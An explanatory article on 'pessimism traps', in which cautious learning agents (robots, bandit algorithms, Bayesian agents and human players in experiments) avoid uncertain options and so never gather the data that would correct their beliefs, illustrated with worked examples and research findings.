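# Pessimism traps: how cautious agents fail to gather the data that would reduce their uncertainty

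## What is a pessimism trap?

A pessimism trap is a state in which an agent avoids an option because it is uncertain about the results, and stays uncertain because it avoids the option. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and faces their results, such as a person, firm, robot or program. The idea matters most in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, because designers often make these programs avoid the unfamiliar as a safety measure. Philosophers and economists also use the term for a social pattern in which people copy others' poor choices, as Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions*.

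Three conditions together produce the trap:

- The agent penalises uncertainty, and heavily enough to outweigh whatever advantage it expects from the uncertain option.
- Only the agent's own visits to that option would reduce the uncertainty. Experience gathered elsewhere does not carry over.
- Nothing outside the agent (a teacher, a map, another machine's records) supplies the missing data.

### A robot that knows half a building

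A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels from a post room to a laboratory. Before it started work, staff drove it around the west wing for a week, so it has good records of that half of the building and none of the east wing. The western route takes six minutes. A corridor through the east wing is wide, flat and nearly always empty, and would take three. The robot treats every unmapped corridor as dangerous, so it never enters this one.

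The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, including its position, speed and remaining charge. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Reward is the number the designers use to score results. Here they deduct one point per minute, so the western trip earns −6. The value of a route is the total reward the robot can expect from taking it. To estimate values before it moves, the robot uses a world model, a learned predictor of what will follow from its actions.

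*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a catalogue of self-defeating behaviour in robots, describes almost the same machine under the name "exploration paralysis". In its example, a small grid has a mapped, safe patch on the left and unknown cells on the right, where the goal lies. If the penalty on uncertainty is slightly too high, the robot wanders inside the patch, replanning often, and never crosses the border.

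### Ignorance and randomness

A world model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is randomness in the world itself, called aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the lift in the west wing takes anywhere from one to four minutes, depending on who else wants it. After a thousand rides, the robot would know how often each wait occurs, but it still couldn't predict the next one exactly. The second reason is a lack of data. This is called epistemic uncertainty, which *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes as reducible, in principle, by observing more data. For example, the robot has no data about the east corridor, and one trip would remove most of its uncertainty about it. Only epistemic uncertainty can sustain a pessimism trap, because only this kind would shrink if the agent collected more data.

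Risk due to chance and uncertainty due to lack of data are easy to confuse in practice. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to avoid rare, very costly outcomes in a maze with two paths to the goal. On the short path, a guard occasionally appeared and made the trip far too costly. The long path had a fixed, acceptable cost, so it was the cautious choice. But when the guard was rare enough, the agent took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which the agent had explored too little to correct. More data could have corrected that estimate, but it would not have removed the risk from the guard, who appeared by chance.

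### Why anyone would want a pessimistic agent

A confidence interval is the range of values that are plausible given the data, at a stated level of confidence. More observations make it narrower. A pessimistic agent judges each option by its worst plausible outcome, for example the lower end of the interval, while an optimistic agent uses the upper end and so tends to choose options it has not tried.

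Pessimism has a solid justification. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions. One pays off 99% of the time and has been tried 10,000 times in the dataset. The other 999 each pay off 1% of the time and have been tried once. About ten of those poor actions will have paid off on their only trial, which gives them a perfect average. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always pick a bad one.

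Confidence intervals fix this. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, an action's true success rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 1.22/√n below its average over n trials. For the good action that margin is roughly 0.012, so its lower bound stays near 0.97 or 0.98. For a lucky bad action the margin exceeds 1 and the lower bound is zero, so the pessimist correctly picks the good action.

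Buckman and colleagues turn the example into a general guarantee. An agent that trusts the recorded averages can go badly wrong if it overestimates even one policy, whereas a pessimistic agent does well as long as the record contains one good policy whose value it does not underestimate by much. The guarantee puts no limit on how badly the agent underestimates the other policies, so it still holds if the east corridor stays at the bottom of the robot's list.

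In that result, Buckman's agent learns offline, from recorded experience that it cannot add to. It loses no information by avoiding the unknown, because it had no way to gather any. An online learner gathers data as it acts, so its choices determine what it will know later. On its first morning, the delivery robot is more or less in the offline agent's position. By its hundredth delivery, it could have learned something from each of the previous ninety-nine, but it is still following a rule suited to an agent that cannot learn any more.

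Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with a stated reference policy, which is usually the best possible policy, as it is in Ma and Lee. Compared with always using the east corridor, the robot loses three points per delivery, or ten hours over 200 deliveries, and its regret keeps growing at the same rate. An optimistic robot would have found the corridor on the first day, but it would also have headed towards an open stairwell if there had been one. A fall down the stairs may be an irreversible error, meaning that no later behaviour can restore what was lost.

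### Turning doubt into a penalty

For an agent to penalise its own ignorance, it needs a number for it. A common method is to train several neural networks on the same records, with some variation in the starting point or the sample of data that each receives. Where data are plentiful the networks' predictions agree. Where data are missing, nothing pulls the predictions together, and their disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The agent then ranks its options by

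penalised value = estimated value − λ × uncertainty

where λ (lambda) is a constant that the designer picks. *MOPO* (2020), a method for offline learning, introduced this kind of penalty on a learned world model's predictions, and it has become standard.

Suppose the delivery robot has five such networks. All five predict six minutes for the western route. For the east corridor, they extrapolate from the west wing and predict 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 minutes. The average is 4 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2. With λ set at 2, the corridor scores −4 − (2 × 2) = −8 and the western route scores −6, so the robot goes west even though its best estimate is that the corridor is two minutes faster. The two routes tie at λ = 1, and below that the robot tries the corridor.

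Behaviour can depend sharply on this constant. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, entirely inside a world model with five prediction networks, and subtracted λ times the variance of the networks' predictions from the reward. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies exploited errors in the model and failed under the true dynamics, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 1, it walked well. At 2 or more, it often stood in place or made small, useless movements. These values do not transfer to other systems, because they depend on the units of reward and uncertainty. Because the data set was fixed, the experiment shows excessive caution but not the full loop, in which a robot that stands still learns from its own experience and so collects mostly data about standing still.

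Uncertainty can be estimated from prediction error as well as from disagreement between networks. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, trained a network to reconstruct the situations and actions in the record. The network does worse on unfamiliar material, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an action is, and they subtracted that error from the reward. They called this "anti-exploration" because researchers who want an agent to explore add the same quantities to the reward. The survey *World Models* (2026) compares the two uses in Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement to draw the agent towards what its model predicts poorly, and MOPO, which penalises disagreement to push the agent away and can leave it trapped.

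Some designers use a cut-off instead of a sliding penalty. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter that overrides a robot's planned action when it would lead to a known failure or to a region where the world model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold from held-out data, so that the filter correctly classifies familiar transitions with a chosen probability. They note that too strict a threshold makes the filter overly conservative. For the delivery robot, a cut-off would be harsher than a penalty, because the robot could not enter the corridor however much time it expected to save.

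### The loop, one delivery at a time

On Monday a parcel arrives. The robot compares −6 with −8 and goes west. The trip adds six more minutes of west-wing records, and the five networks train on them overnight. Their predictions for the west wing get slightly closer together, but their predictions for the east corridor still range from 1 to 7 minutes because they have no observations of it. On Tuesday the comparison gives the same result, and the robot goes west again. After a year it knows the west wing in great detail but still has learned nothing about the corridor.

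Suppose a ladder had blocked the western route on Monday and forced the robot to go east. The robot would have recorded a three-minute trip. After training on that record, the networks' predictions might average 3 minutes with a spread of 0.3, for a score of −3.6, and the robot would have used the corridor from then on. Without the ladder, the robot's own rule prevents it from making the one trip that would have changed its route.

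The opposite mistake does not last. If the robot had wrongly expected the corridor to take one minute, it would have gone there and found out. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in learners generally. They retry options they overrate, which corrects the error, but they avoid options they underrate, so that error remains.

Removing any of the three conditions breaks the loop. With λ at 0.5, the corridor scores −5 and the robot goes to look. If the east wing is built like the west wing, and the networks have learned what corridors in this building are like, more driving in the west may bring their predictions about the east closer together without a visit. Buckman and colleagues point out that observations of other states can reduce uncertainty when a system generalises. The missing data can also come from outside, if a technician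 uploads a floor plan or a second robot shares its logs. Both kinds of help can be partial. A floor plan, for example, shows that the corridor exists but not whether people leave boxes in it.

### Caution that is not a trap

The west wing has a staircase, and the robot's records include a test in which a similar machine tipped over on the top step. All five networks predict a fall. They hardly disagree, so the penalty is negligible and the low estimated value alone keeps the robot away. More data would only confirm that estimate. Avoiding the staircase is justified caution about a known danger, whereas the robot avoids the corridor because it has no data about it. Seo and colleagues similarly distinguish "known failures", which the model predicts with confidence, from failures that may occur in situations missing from its training data.

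Designers who penalise uncertainty assume that the unfamiliar is often dangerous. That is reasonable in the block-stacking game Jenga, one of Seo and colleagues' test tasks, because most of the ways the tower can fall never appeared in training. In other settings the assumption fails. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, some of them hidden from its sensors at times. The robot collided in 26% of runs with no penalty and 34% with a heavy penalty on the model's disagreement. Disagreement barely correlated with closeness to a collision (about 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the penalty steered the robot into regions that were predictable but sometimes crowded. A penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1%. Wang confines the finding to settings where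 the robot sees only part of its surroundings and harm jumps suddenly, as it does in a crash. A busy building is such a setting, and an uncertainty penalty there might keep the robot out of half the floor without making it any safer.

The robot cannot tell from its own records whether its caution is wasted. If the east corridor ended in an open lift shaft, the five predictions could be the same and the loop would run as before, but avoiding the corridor would be the right policy. Telling these two cases apart requires information from outside the loop.

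A single refusal to act is not a trap either. The robot may stay out of the corridor on Monday because the lights are off and enter it on Tuesday, or it may stop at the entrance to scan. Howard contrasts a cat that sensibly sniffs at the door of a new room before going in with a hungry cat that keeps circling the doorway and takes in nothing new, although there is food inside. Howard also distinguishes exploration paralysis from ordinary indecision, in which a robot hesitates between two routes it already knows. To detect exploration paralysis, Howard proposes watching the robot over a period of time for three signs: it almost never crosses into unmapped space, its need to do so keeps growing, and it goes on making new plans.

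## Why does caution fail to correct itself?

A diner who avoids a restaurant after one unusually bad meal never learns that the meal was unusual. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this tendency of underestimates to outlast overestimates the "hot stove effect". The name alludes to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

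Denrell and March showed that learners can become reluctant to try risky or new things simply by repeating what has worked, even if they don't dislike risk or change. Risky and new options can look worse at first than they are, and a learner that drops them early never sees the better results. Observers usually attribute this reluctance in people and companies to their character. The bias is weaker in learners that adapt slowly, choose imprecisely or remember unreliably, but these learners also persist longer with options that really are poor.

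An agent can therefore get stuck even if it doesn't penalise uncertainty. A penalty makes the problem worse, because having little or no experience with an option is then enough to keep the agent away from it, even without a bad first experience.

### Sampling less is enough

Denrell later extended the theory to learners who choose an option less often after it disappoints them but don't abandon it. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of university A may still hire a few from university B when too few of A's graduates accept its offers.

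In Denrell's worked example, an option's true average payoff is zero, and individual payoffs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more, and if it is negative, it takes only one more. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples. If the first two samples average +1, ten more bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more brings it up only to about −0.67. High and low starts are equally common, but the extra samples correct low starts less. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

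The general formula for this set-up is

expected error = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, k is the number of initial samples, and h and l are the numbers of further samples after a good and a bad start. Noisier payoffs make the error larger. So does a bigger gap between h and l: with l at 0, so that a bad start ends all sampling, the error in the example grows from −0.141 to −0.235. The two cases differ more over time. A learner that keeps sampling, however rarely, will see its error shrink towards zero, whereas a learner that has stopped keeps its error for good.

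Better reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because most learners that account for their uncertainty still undervalue their option. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possibilities, and revises the weights by the rules of probability as data arrive. Unlike the simple averager, it allows for the size of its sample. Denrell gave such learners options whose true averages came from a bell curve centred on zero. Only half of the options were below zero, but with a payoff variance of 1, 53.4% of the learners ended up believing that theirs was, and with a variance of 5, 57.7% did. Their beliefs were still unbiased on average, because the learners with low opinions had taken fewer samples and so held milder, less certain beliefs, while a smaller group held stronger high opinions.

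### A better option that never wins

The diner in the restaurant case had bad luck, but a pessimistic agent can reject the better option even when its record of that option is exactly right.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study agents that begin with recorded data and then start to act. Their pessimistic rule picks the option with the highest lower bound, which is the observed average minus a margin of

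√(log(K/δ) / 2n)

where K is the number of options, n is the number of times the agent has tried this one, δ sets the allowed chance of error and the logarithm is natural. This is Hoeffding's bound again, slightly widened to cover all K options at once. For two options and a δ of 0.05, it comes to about 1.36/√n. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the record looks like this:

| Option | Trials | Observed average | Margin | Lower bound |
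|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.457 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.021 |

Suppose also that both averages are correct, so B's true average reward is 0.7. The agent picks A. The new trial narrows A's margin a little and adds nothing to B's record. Sentenac and colleagues define an option's lower bound as the highest value it has reached so far, so A's bound can never fall below 0.457. B's stays at 0.021 until the agent tries B, which it has no reason to do. The agent therefore keeps choosing A for ever, even though it estimates that B is better, and loses 0.2 per round, or 200 over a thousand rounds.

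A modest number of trials would supply the missing evidence. If B's observed average held at 0.7, 28 more trials would lift its lower bound past A's current 0.457, and 43 would lift it above 0.5, A's true average. If B's true average were only 0.3, those 43 trials would yield 8.6 less in total than choosing A. If B's true average is 0.7, an agent that stays with A loses the same amount over 43 rounds, and the loss keeps growing for as long as it stays.

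An optimistic rule would try B at once, because B's upper bound is 1.379 and A's is 0.543. If B's new payoffs averaged 0.3, its upper bound would drop below A's after about 40 trials. The agent would then correct its mistake by going back to A, having earned about 8 points less than if it had stayed with A. This estimate assumes that a bad trial affects only that trial's payoff, so it would not apply if a single trial of B could wreck the agent.

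### Regret that never levels off

Sentenac and colleagues prove that the lower-bound rule's regret, measured against always choosing the best option, can grow in direct proportion to T, the number of rounds the agent plays. If the least-tried option has m recorded trials, and m is at least five, there is a problem in which the rule's expected regret is at least 0.15 × T/√m. When m is 100, that is at least 150 points over 10,000 rounds and 1,500 over 100,000.

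In the proof, the best option has the shortest record, with only m payoffs. These follow a bell curve with a true average of 0.5 + 1/√m and a standard deviation of 1. A second option always yields 0.5, and any others yield nothing. The average of m payoffs has a standard deviation of 1/√m, so there is a little over a 15% chance that the best option's recorded average is more than one standard deviation too low, which puts it below 0.5.

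When this happens, the best option has a lower average than the second option and a margin at least as wide, so the rule picks the second option. The reward is 0.5, as expected, and the second option's lower bound rises slightly while the best option's stays the same. Every later round therefore has the same result, with a loss of 1/√m each time. Multiplying that loss by the 15% chance and by T gives the formula. The initial bad luck is the hot stove effect, and the lower-bound rule makes it permanent.

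Halving the loss per round would have taken a record with four times as many trials, and playing more rounds does not reduce it. Sentenac and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the regret with nearly the same form, so the quality of the original record largely determines how much the agent can lose per round. Under the optimistic rule, worst-case regret over long runs grows roughly with √(KT). If the agent plays a hundred times as many rounds, the optimist's regret rises about tenfold, while the pessimist's rises a hundredfold.

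These are worst cases. Over a short run, when the record mostly covers good options, the lower-bound rule can outperform the optimistic rule, which starts by trying the options with the fewest trials. Sentenac and colleagues propose a rule that combines the two and explores only when its exploration budget is large enough.

### A fear that nothing contradicts

One might hope that an agent with the truth among its hypotheses would eventually discard the false ones. Bayes' rule shows why it may not. For any two world models, the rule is

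new ratio of weights = old ratio × (probability of the new data under model 1 / probability under model 2)

If both models give the new data the same probability, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the ratio does not change.

The delivery robot has two models of its building. In the first, the east corridor is a clear three-minute route. In the second, the corridor ends in an open lift shaft, and a fall loses the robot 1,000 points. The robot gives the second model a weight of 1%, which is odds of 99 to 1 against. Both models make the same predictions about the west wing, so each trip there multiplies those odds by 1, and after a year of deliveries through the west wing they are still 99 to 1.

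At those odds, the robot's expected loss on one trip through the corridor is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 13 points. On the western route it loses 6. A robot that considers only the current delivery will therefore go west every day. An ordinary weighted average is enough to produce this choice, without any added penalty for uncertainty.

Planning ahead can break this pattern, because a patient robot counts the benefit of what it would learn. Over 200 deliveries, a robot that always goes west loses 1,200 points. One that tries the corridor once and then uses the better route loses about 616 on average, including the risk of a fall, so the patient robot should try it. But if a fall would end the robot's working life, and the designers put the total loss at more than about 60,600 points, even the patient robot avoids the corridor and the odds remain at 99 to 1.

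Leike and Hutter proved a theorem about this kind of case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The theorem concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a computer could simulate, and no real machine could run it in full. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent because its range of hypotheses is so wide. If AIXI gets stuck, then, the cause is not that it considers too few hypotheses.

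Leike and Hutter showed that any computable policy, even a foolish one, can be given a "dogmatic prior", under which any departure from the policy very probably leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, describes the construction. Each ordinary environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first departure, and the prior puts much more weight on the twin. As long as the agent follows the policy, its observations fit both environments equally well, so the twin keeps its greater weight. AIXI will depart only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy, since it then has little to lose.

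Ordinary priors can also end exploration, not just the dogmatic ones that nobody would choose on purpose. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, explains an earlier theorem by Orseau, later treated by Leike. In effect, a Bayesian agent eventually judges that its current policy is good enough and that further exploration is not worth the expected loss. It may be wrong, and once it has stopped exploring it is unlikely to find out.

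This depends on the models making the same predictions about every place the agent visits. If the lift-shaft model also predicted a cold draught in the west wing, every trip there without a draught would count against it. Frightening hypotheses are hardest to refute when they concern only places the agent avoids.

### Learners that see only the cases they accept

The same gap in the evidence affects classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, when they learn the outcome only for cases they accept. Researchers call this apple tasting, a name that *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces to a 1992 toy problem by Helmbold and colleagues, set in a packing plant. A learner sees apples one by one and can find out whether each is good only by tasting it. In the formal version, which *Apple Tasting* (2023) uses, the learner predicts 1 or 0 for each case and sees the true answer only if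 it predicted 1. Practical examples include spam filtering and hiring, where a company learns much more about the applicants it interviews than about those it turns away.

Bank lending has this structure too. Suppose a hypothetical bank lends to a group of applicants only if it is 95% confident that at least 80% of them would repay. It has made ten loans to self-employed beekeepers, and all ten were repaid. The Hoeffding margin for ten trials is about 0.39, so the lower bound on the repayment rate is 0.61 and the bank turns down the eleventh beekeeper. It would need 38 loans without a default to meet its own standard, but it has stopped lending to beekeepers, so the count stays at ten. The bank's policy may look excellent in its records, because they include every borrower who defaulted but can't identify the applicants it refused who would have repaid.

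A program can still learn from one-sided feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that if a program can learn any given set of classification rules in the easiest standard setting, where it sees every answer, then a program can also learn that set from one-sided feedback, even without random choices. The learner has to accept some cases it doubts, and it may make more mistakes than it would if it saw every answer.

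In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) work out how many mistakes a learner makes when it can choose which apple to consider next. If one of the rules the learner is considering is correct for every apple, the number of mistakes over n apples follows one of four patterns, depending on the set of rules. It stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of n, grows roughly with √n, or grows in proportion to n.

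A simple case shows where a square root can come from. Suppose 10,000 apples come in 100 varieties, with 100 apples of each, and at most one variety is good. A learner that tastes one apple of each variety makes up to 100 mistakes. A learner that tastes nothing also makes 100 mistakes if a good variety exists, because it misses every apple of that variety. In both cases the maximum is √10,000. With a million apples split evenly among the same 100 varieties, tasting one of each still leads to at most 100 mistakes, but tasting nothing can lead to 10,000.

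As a remedy, Helmbold and colleagues proposed tasting a random selection of the apples that the learner would otherwise reject. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this idea to a program that can follow a rule of thumb or consult an expert. The program asks the expert when it predicts that the expert would disagree with the rule. If it asked only then, it would never discover the disagreements it had failed to predict, so it also asks in a random share of the other cases. It does this more often when some of the rule's suggestions are much more common than others. The remedy is practical when a wrong acceptance does little harm, such as an unpleasant mouthful of apple or a little of the expert's time spent on an unnecessary question.

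### Why the tested option keeps its advantage

Economists have found the same pattern in people with ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. This dislike is a human counterpart of the robot's uncertainty penalty. Someone who has it may accept a bet on a fair coin but refuse one on a coin of unknown bias, even at better odds.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, study self-confirming equilibria in a model of large populations whose members play the same game many times against changing opponents. In such an equilibrium, each player does what seems best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe as a result contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about strategies the player never uses. Hayek described this possibility in 1937, writing that an equilibrium may exist only because "some people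 have no chance of learning about facts" that would change their plans (quoted in Formenti, 2026, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*).

In the 2015 paper's main example, a player can either decline to play and take a sure payoff of, say, 1.25, or enter one of two games and guess whether an opponent will choose heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. The high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. If opponents choose heads half the time, the low-stakes game pays an average of 1.5 and the high-stakes game an average of 2.

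Players who are neutral about ambiguity settle in the high-stakes game because, whatever they believe about their opponents, they expect to average at least 2 by guessing the likelier side. Players who judge each choice by its worst case may decline both games forever. Since they never play, they cannot rule out that every opponent will choose the side they did not guess, which would leave them with 1 in the low-stakes game and 0 in the high-stakes game. Players with moderate ambiguity aversion can settle in the low-stakes game. They know from long experience that it is worth 1.5, but they lack such knowledge of the high-stakes game and value it less because of that uncertainty.

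The general theorem is that as ambiguity aversion increases, every self-confirming equilibrium survives and new ones may appear. A player who has used a strategy for a long time knows its average payoff, which does not depend on the player's attitude to ambiguity. But the value the player puts on an untested strategy falls as aversion rises, so a player who had no reason to switch before still has none. The theorem requires players to observe their own payoffs, since otherwise the tested strategy would remain ambiguous too.

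Here a player can escape the trap by entering the high-stakes game and tossing a fair coin to decide the guess, which earns 2 on average whatever the opponents do. Battigalli and colleagues note that if players can commit to following the coin toss, nobody declines or chooses the low-stakes game. The delivery robot has no equivalent option, because a coin toss can't change what is at the end of the corridor.

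These equilibria describe where players can end up. In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) study how a single decision-maker who can experiment, and who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, gets there. They call the well-tested actions "certainty traps". In their example, one-third of the balls in an urn are black, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. Each round, the player bets on black or yellow and learns only whether the bet won. The player considers three possibilities equally likely: the other balls are all yellow, all green, or half of each. Black wins one-third of the time under all three, so a player who always bets on black never changes these beliefs, just as the robot kept its odds of 99 to 1.

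A short experiment may not be enough. Suppose the player bets on yellow once, then stays with yellow after a win or returns to black for good after a loss. If two-thirds of the balls are yellow, the first bet still has a one-in-three chance of losing. A player who loses it will bet on black forever and win half as often as they would have with yellow. Greater ambiguity aversion tends to discourage even this single trial.

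The players in both papers assume that one of the models they are considering is true. Formenti studies players who fear that all of their models are wrong. For them, greater aversion to uncertainty does not always enlarge the set of stable outcomes, probably because someone who distrusts every model may also come to doubt the tested strategy. The earlier result holds again if the players observe their payoffs and their fears remain consistent with what they have seen.

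Better feedback has a more dependable effect, and Formenti finds that it shrinks the set of stable outcomes for these players as well. In the urn example, if the player saw the colour of every ball drawn, bets on black would reveal the mixture as quickly as bets on yellow. Battigalli and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2015 paper. If players observe their payoffs, and what they learn about others does not depend on their own choices, ambiguity aversion makes no difference in the long run. Every player ends up with a strategy that is best against what the others actually do.

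## Has the trap been observed in people and machines?

Psychologists have built games in which players learn what an option pays only if they choose it, and compared those players with others who see every option's result. To show a pessimism trap, researchers have to establish that players explore too little, that they believe something false about what they avoid, and that more data would have changed their choice. These findings are easy to confuse. A diner who eats at the same restaurant every night explores very little, but loses nothing if it is the best in town. Another diner may wrongly believe that a mediocre restaurant is terrible, but still wouldn't eat there after learning the truth. The pessimistic agent that Sentenac and colleagues describe can estimate the better option's average payoff accurately and still never choose it.

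### Beans that nobody tries again

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook asked 88 students to survive in a computer game called BeanFest. Beans appeared one at a time, and the player decided whether to eat each one. Good beans added 10 units of energy, bad beans removed 10, and every turn used 1. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, with no simple rule to separate good from bad. A player who declined a bean learned nothing about it.

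After seeing 36 beans three times each, the students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. As the game went on, they had learned to avoid the bad beans but did not eat more of the good ones.

A second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether missing feedback was the cause. One group saw the effect of every bean, including what rejected beans would have done, while the other saw only the effects of the beans they accepted. The second group again did better on bad beans than on good ones, but the first group showed no such difference. If the difference arose because players paid more attention to bad outcomes, it should have appeared in both groups. It also didn't matter whether the instructions were worded in terms of winning points or avoiding losses.

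Encouraging players to take more risks helped, but less than full feedback did. In an experiment with 137 students, one group gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, while the other gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73% of beans and the second 63%. Both still misjudged good beans more often than bad ones, but the gap was smaller in the first group, which tried more beans.

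Fazio and colleagues also planted false beliefs. They gave 75 students handwritten notes, supposedly from earlier players, that described round beans with few speckles as either good or bad, in some cases falsely. Players given a falsely favourable note ate the beans, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as players given a true warning. Most players given a false warning avoided the beans throughout the 15 encounters, and they were the only group that judged the beans inaccurately at the end. The effect depended on players believing the note. In an earlier version with a milder note, only about half the players acted on it, and only they showed the effect.

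The planted warnings show that a false belief can cause avoidance, which then preserves the belief. The full-feedback experiment shows that more data corrects such beliefs, but in its final test players said whether each bean was good or bad, so it measured their opinions rather than their choices.

### One feature is enough to stay safe

Generalising from one option to another can break the trap, but it can also create one. Rich and Gureckis (2015) showed this in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, using a game about harvesting beehives. The bees varied in four features. The dangerous bees, found in a quarter of the hives, were those with a certain combination of two features, such as spots and antennae. Players earned 2 cents for harvesting a friendly hive and lost 10 for harvesting a dangerous one.

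A player who avoids all spotted bees never gets stung, but also gives up the spotted bees without antennae. The player therefore earns 16 cents from every 16 hives instead of the available 24 cents, and cannot detect the loss from their own results.

The 101 adults in the experiment each visited 64 hives before a final test without feedback. Those who had seen results only for the hives they harvested made the correct choice in 71.5% of test trials, compared with 81.5% for those who had seen every result. Their choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, so they were not just guessing more often. On average, they thought 35.8% of hives were dangerous, while the full-feedback group thought 28.2% were. The true figure was 25%. Only 22.9% of those with partial feedback identified the two features that mattered, compared with 40.4% of those with full feedback.

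This experiment covers all three findings because its test recorded choices. The evidence about stated beliefs is the weakest, since both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups also did not differ reliably in points earned, partly because a few players with full feedback kept harvesting nearly everything.

Players with one-sided feedback explored at first but stopped too soon. In the first 16 trials, they harvested more hives than the other players did, presumably because harvesting was their only way to learn.

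The trap has proved hard to prevent. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, reported that people still fell into it after several changes to the task that should have helped. In those experiments about 45% of participants settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% found the full rule, according to Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*

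To test whether more practice would help, Budiono and colleagues had 19 people who had settled on a one-feature rule play another 64 rounds alone. None found the full rule, and almost none of their new experience concerned the bees they were avoiding. Another 25 trapped players watched a partner, in fact a computer program, that always chose correctly. They saw the partner's choices but not the payoffs, and about a third of them escaped. A partner who followed the opposite one-feature rule also approached the bees that the player was wrongly avoiding, but over 90% of people with such a partner stayed trapped. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five later experiments in which most trapped players again stayed trapped after watching a partner who used the best rule.

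A trap can also hide changes in the world. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (2023), Lee, Li and colleagues gave 214 adults a similar bee game and changed the rule partway through without announcing it. If the danger moved from two-legged bees with single wings to those with double wings, for example, a player who avoided all two-legged bees saw no change among the bees they approached. Of the 21 players in this position, none noticed the change and 19 kept their old rule to the end. With full feedback, more than 60% of players eventually learned the new rule.

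### Children who test what they expect to be bad

If adults get trapped because they stop trying things, people who explore more should get trapped less. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, tested this with 16 blocks that players could place on a machine. There were four blocks of each kind: black-spotted, white-spotted, black-striped and white-striped. Three kinds won the player a star or a sticker, and the fourth lost them two. In a first study with 42 adults, 10% worked out the full rule, while 69% settled on a rule about one feature, such as "striped blocks lose".

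A later study compared 45 adults with 64 children aged four to seven. For the first four blocks, players also guessed whether each one would win. Children and adults made similar guesses, but Liquin and Gopnik estimate that when players expected a block to lose, adults still tried it about 6% of the time, six- and seven-year-olds 29%, and four- and five-year-olds 76%. The children were more likely to identify the full rule at the end. Players who had tried more blocks were more likely to find it, and accounting for age did not improve the prediction.

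Gaining this knowledge reduced the youngest children's rewards. They finished with an average of 8.75 stickers, compared with 11.16 stars for the adults. So adults can hold a false belief in this game and still do better than the children who have corrected it, at least over 16 blocks.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how many chances remain to use the result. Suppose a player meets a new and doubtful kind of block, with three more of that kind to come. If the block wins, the player can collect four stars from the four blocks. If it loses, the player loses two stars and avoids the rest. Trying the block gains stars on average if the chance of a win is above one in three. On the last block of that kind, the chance has to be above two in three. An adult who was fairly sure that a block would lose may therefore have been reasonable to leave it alone.

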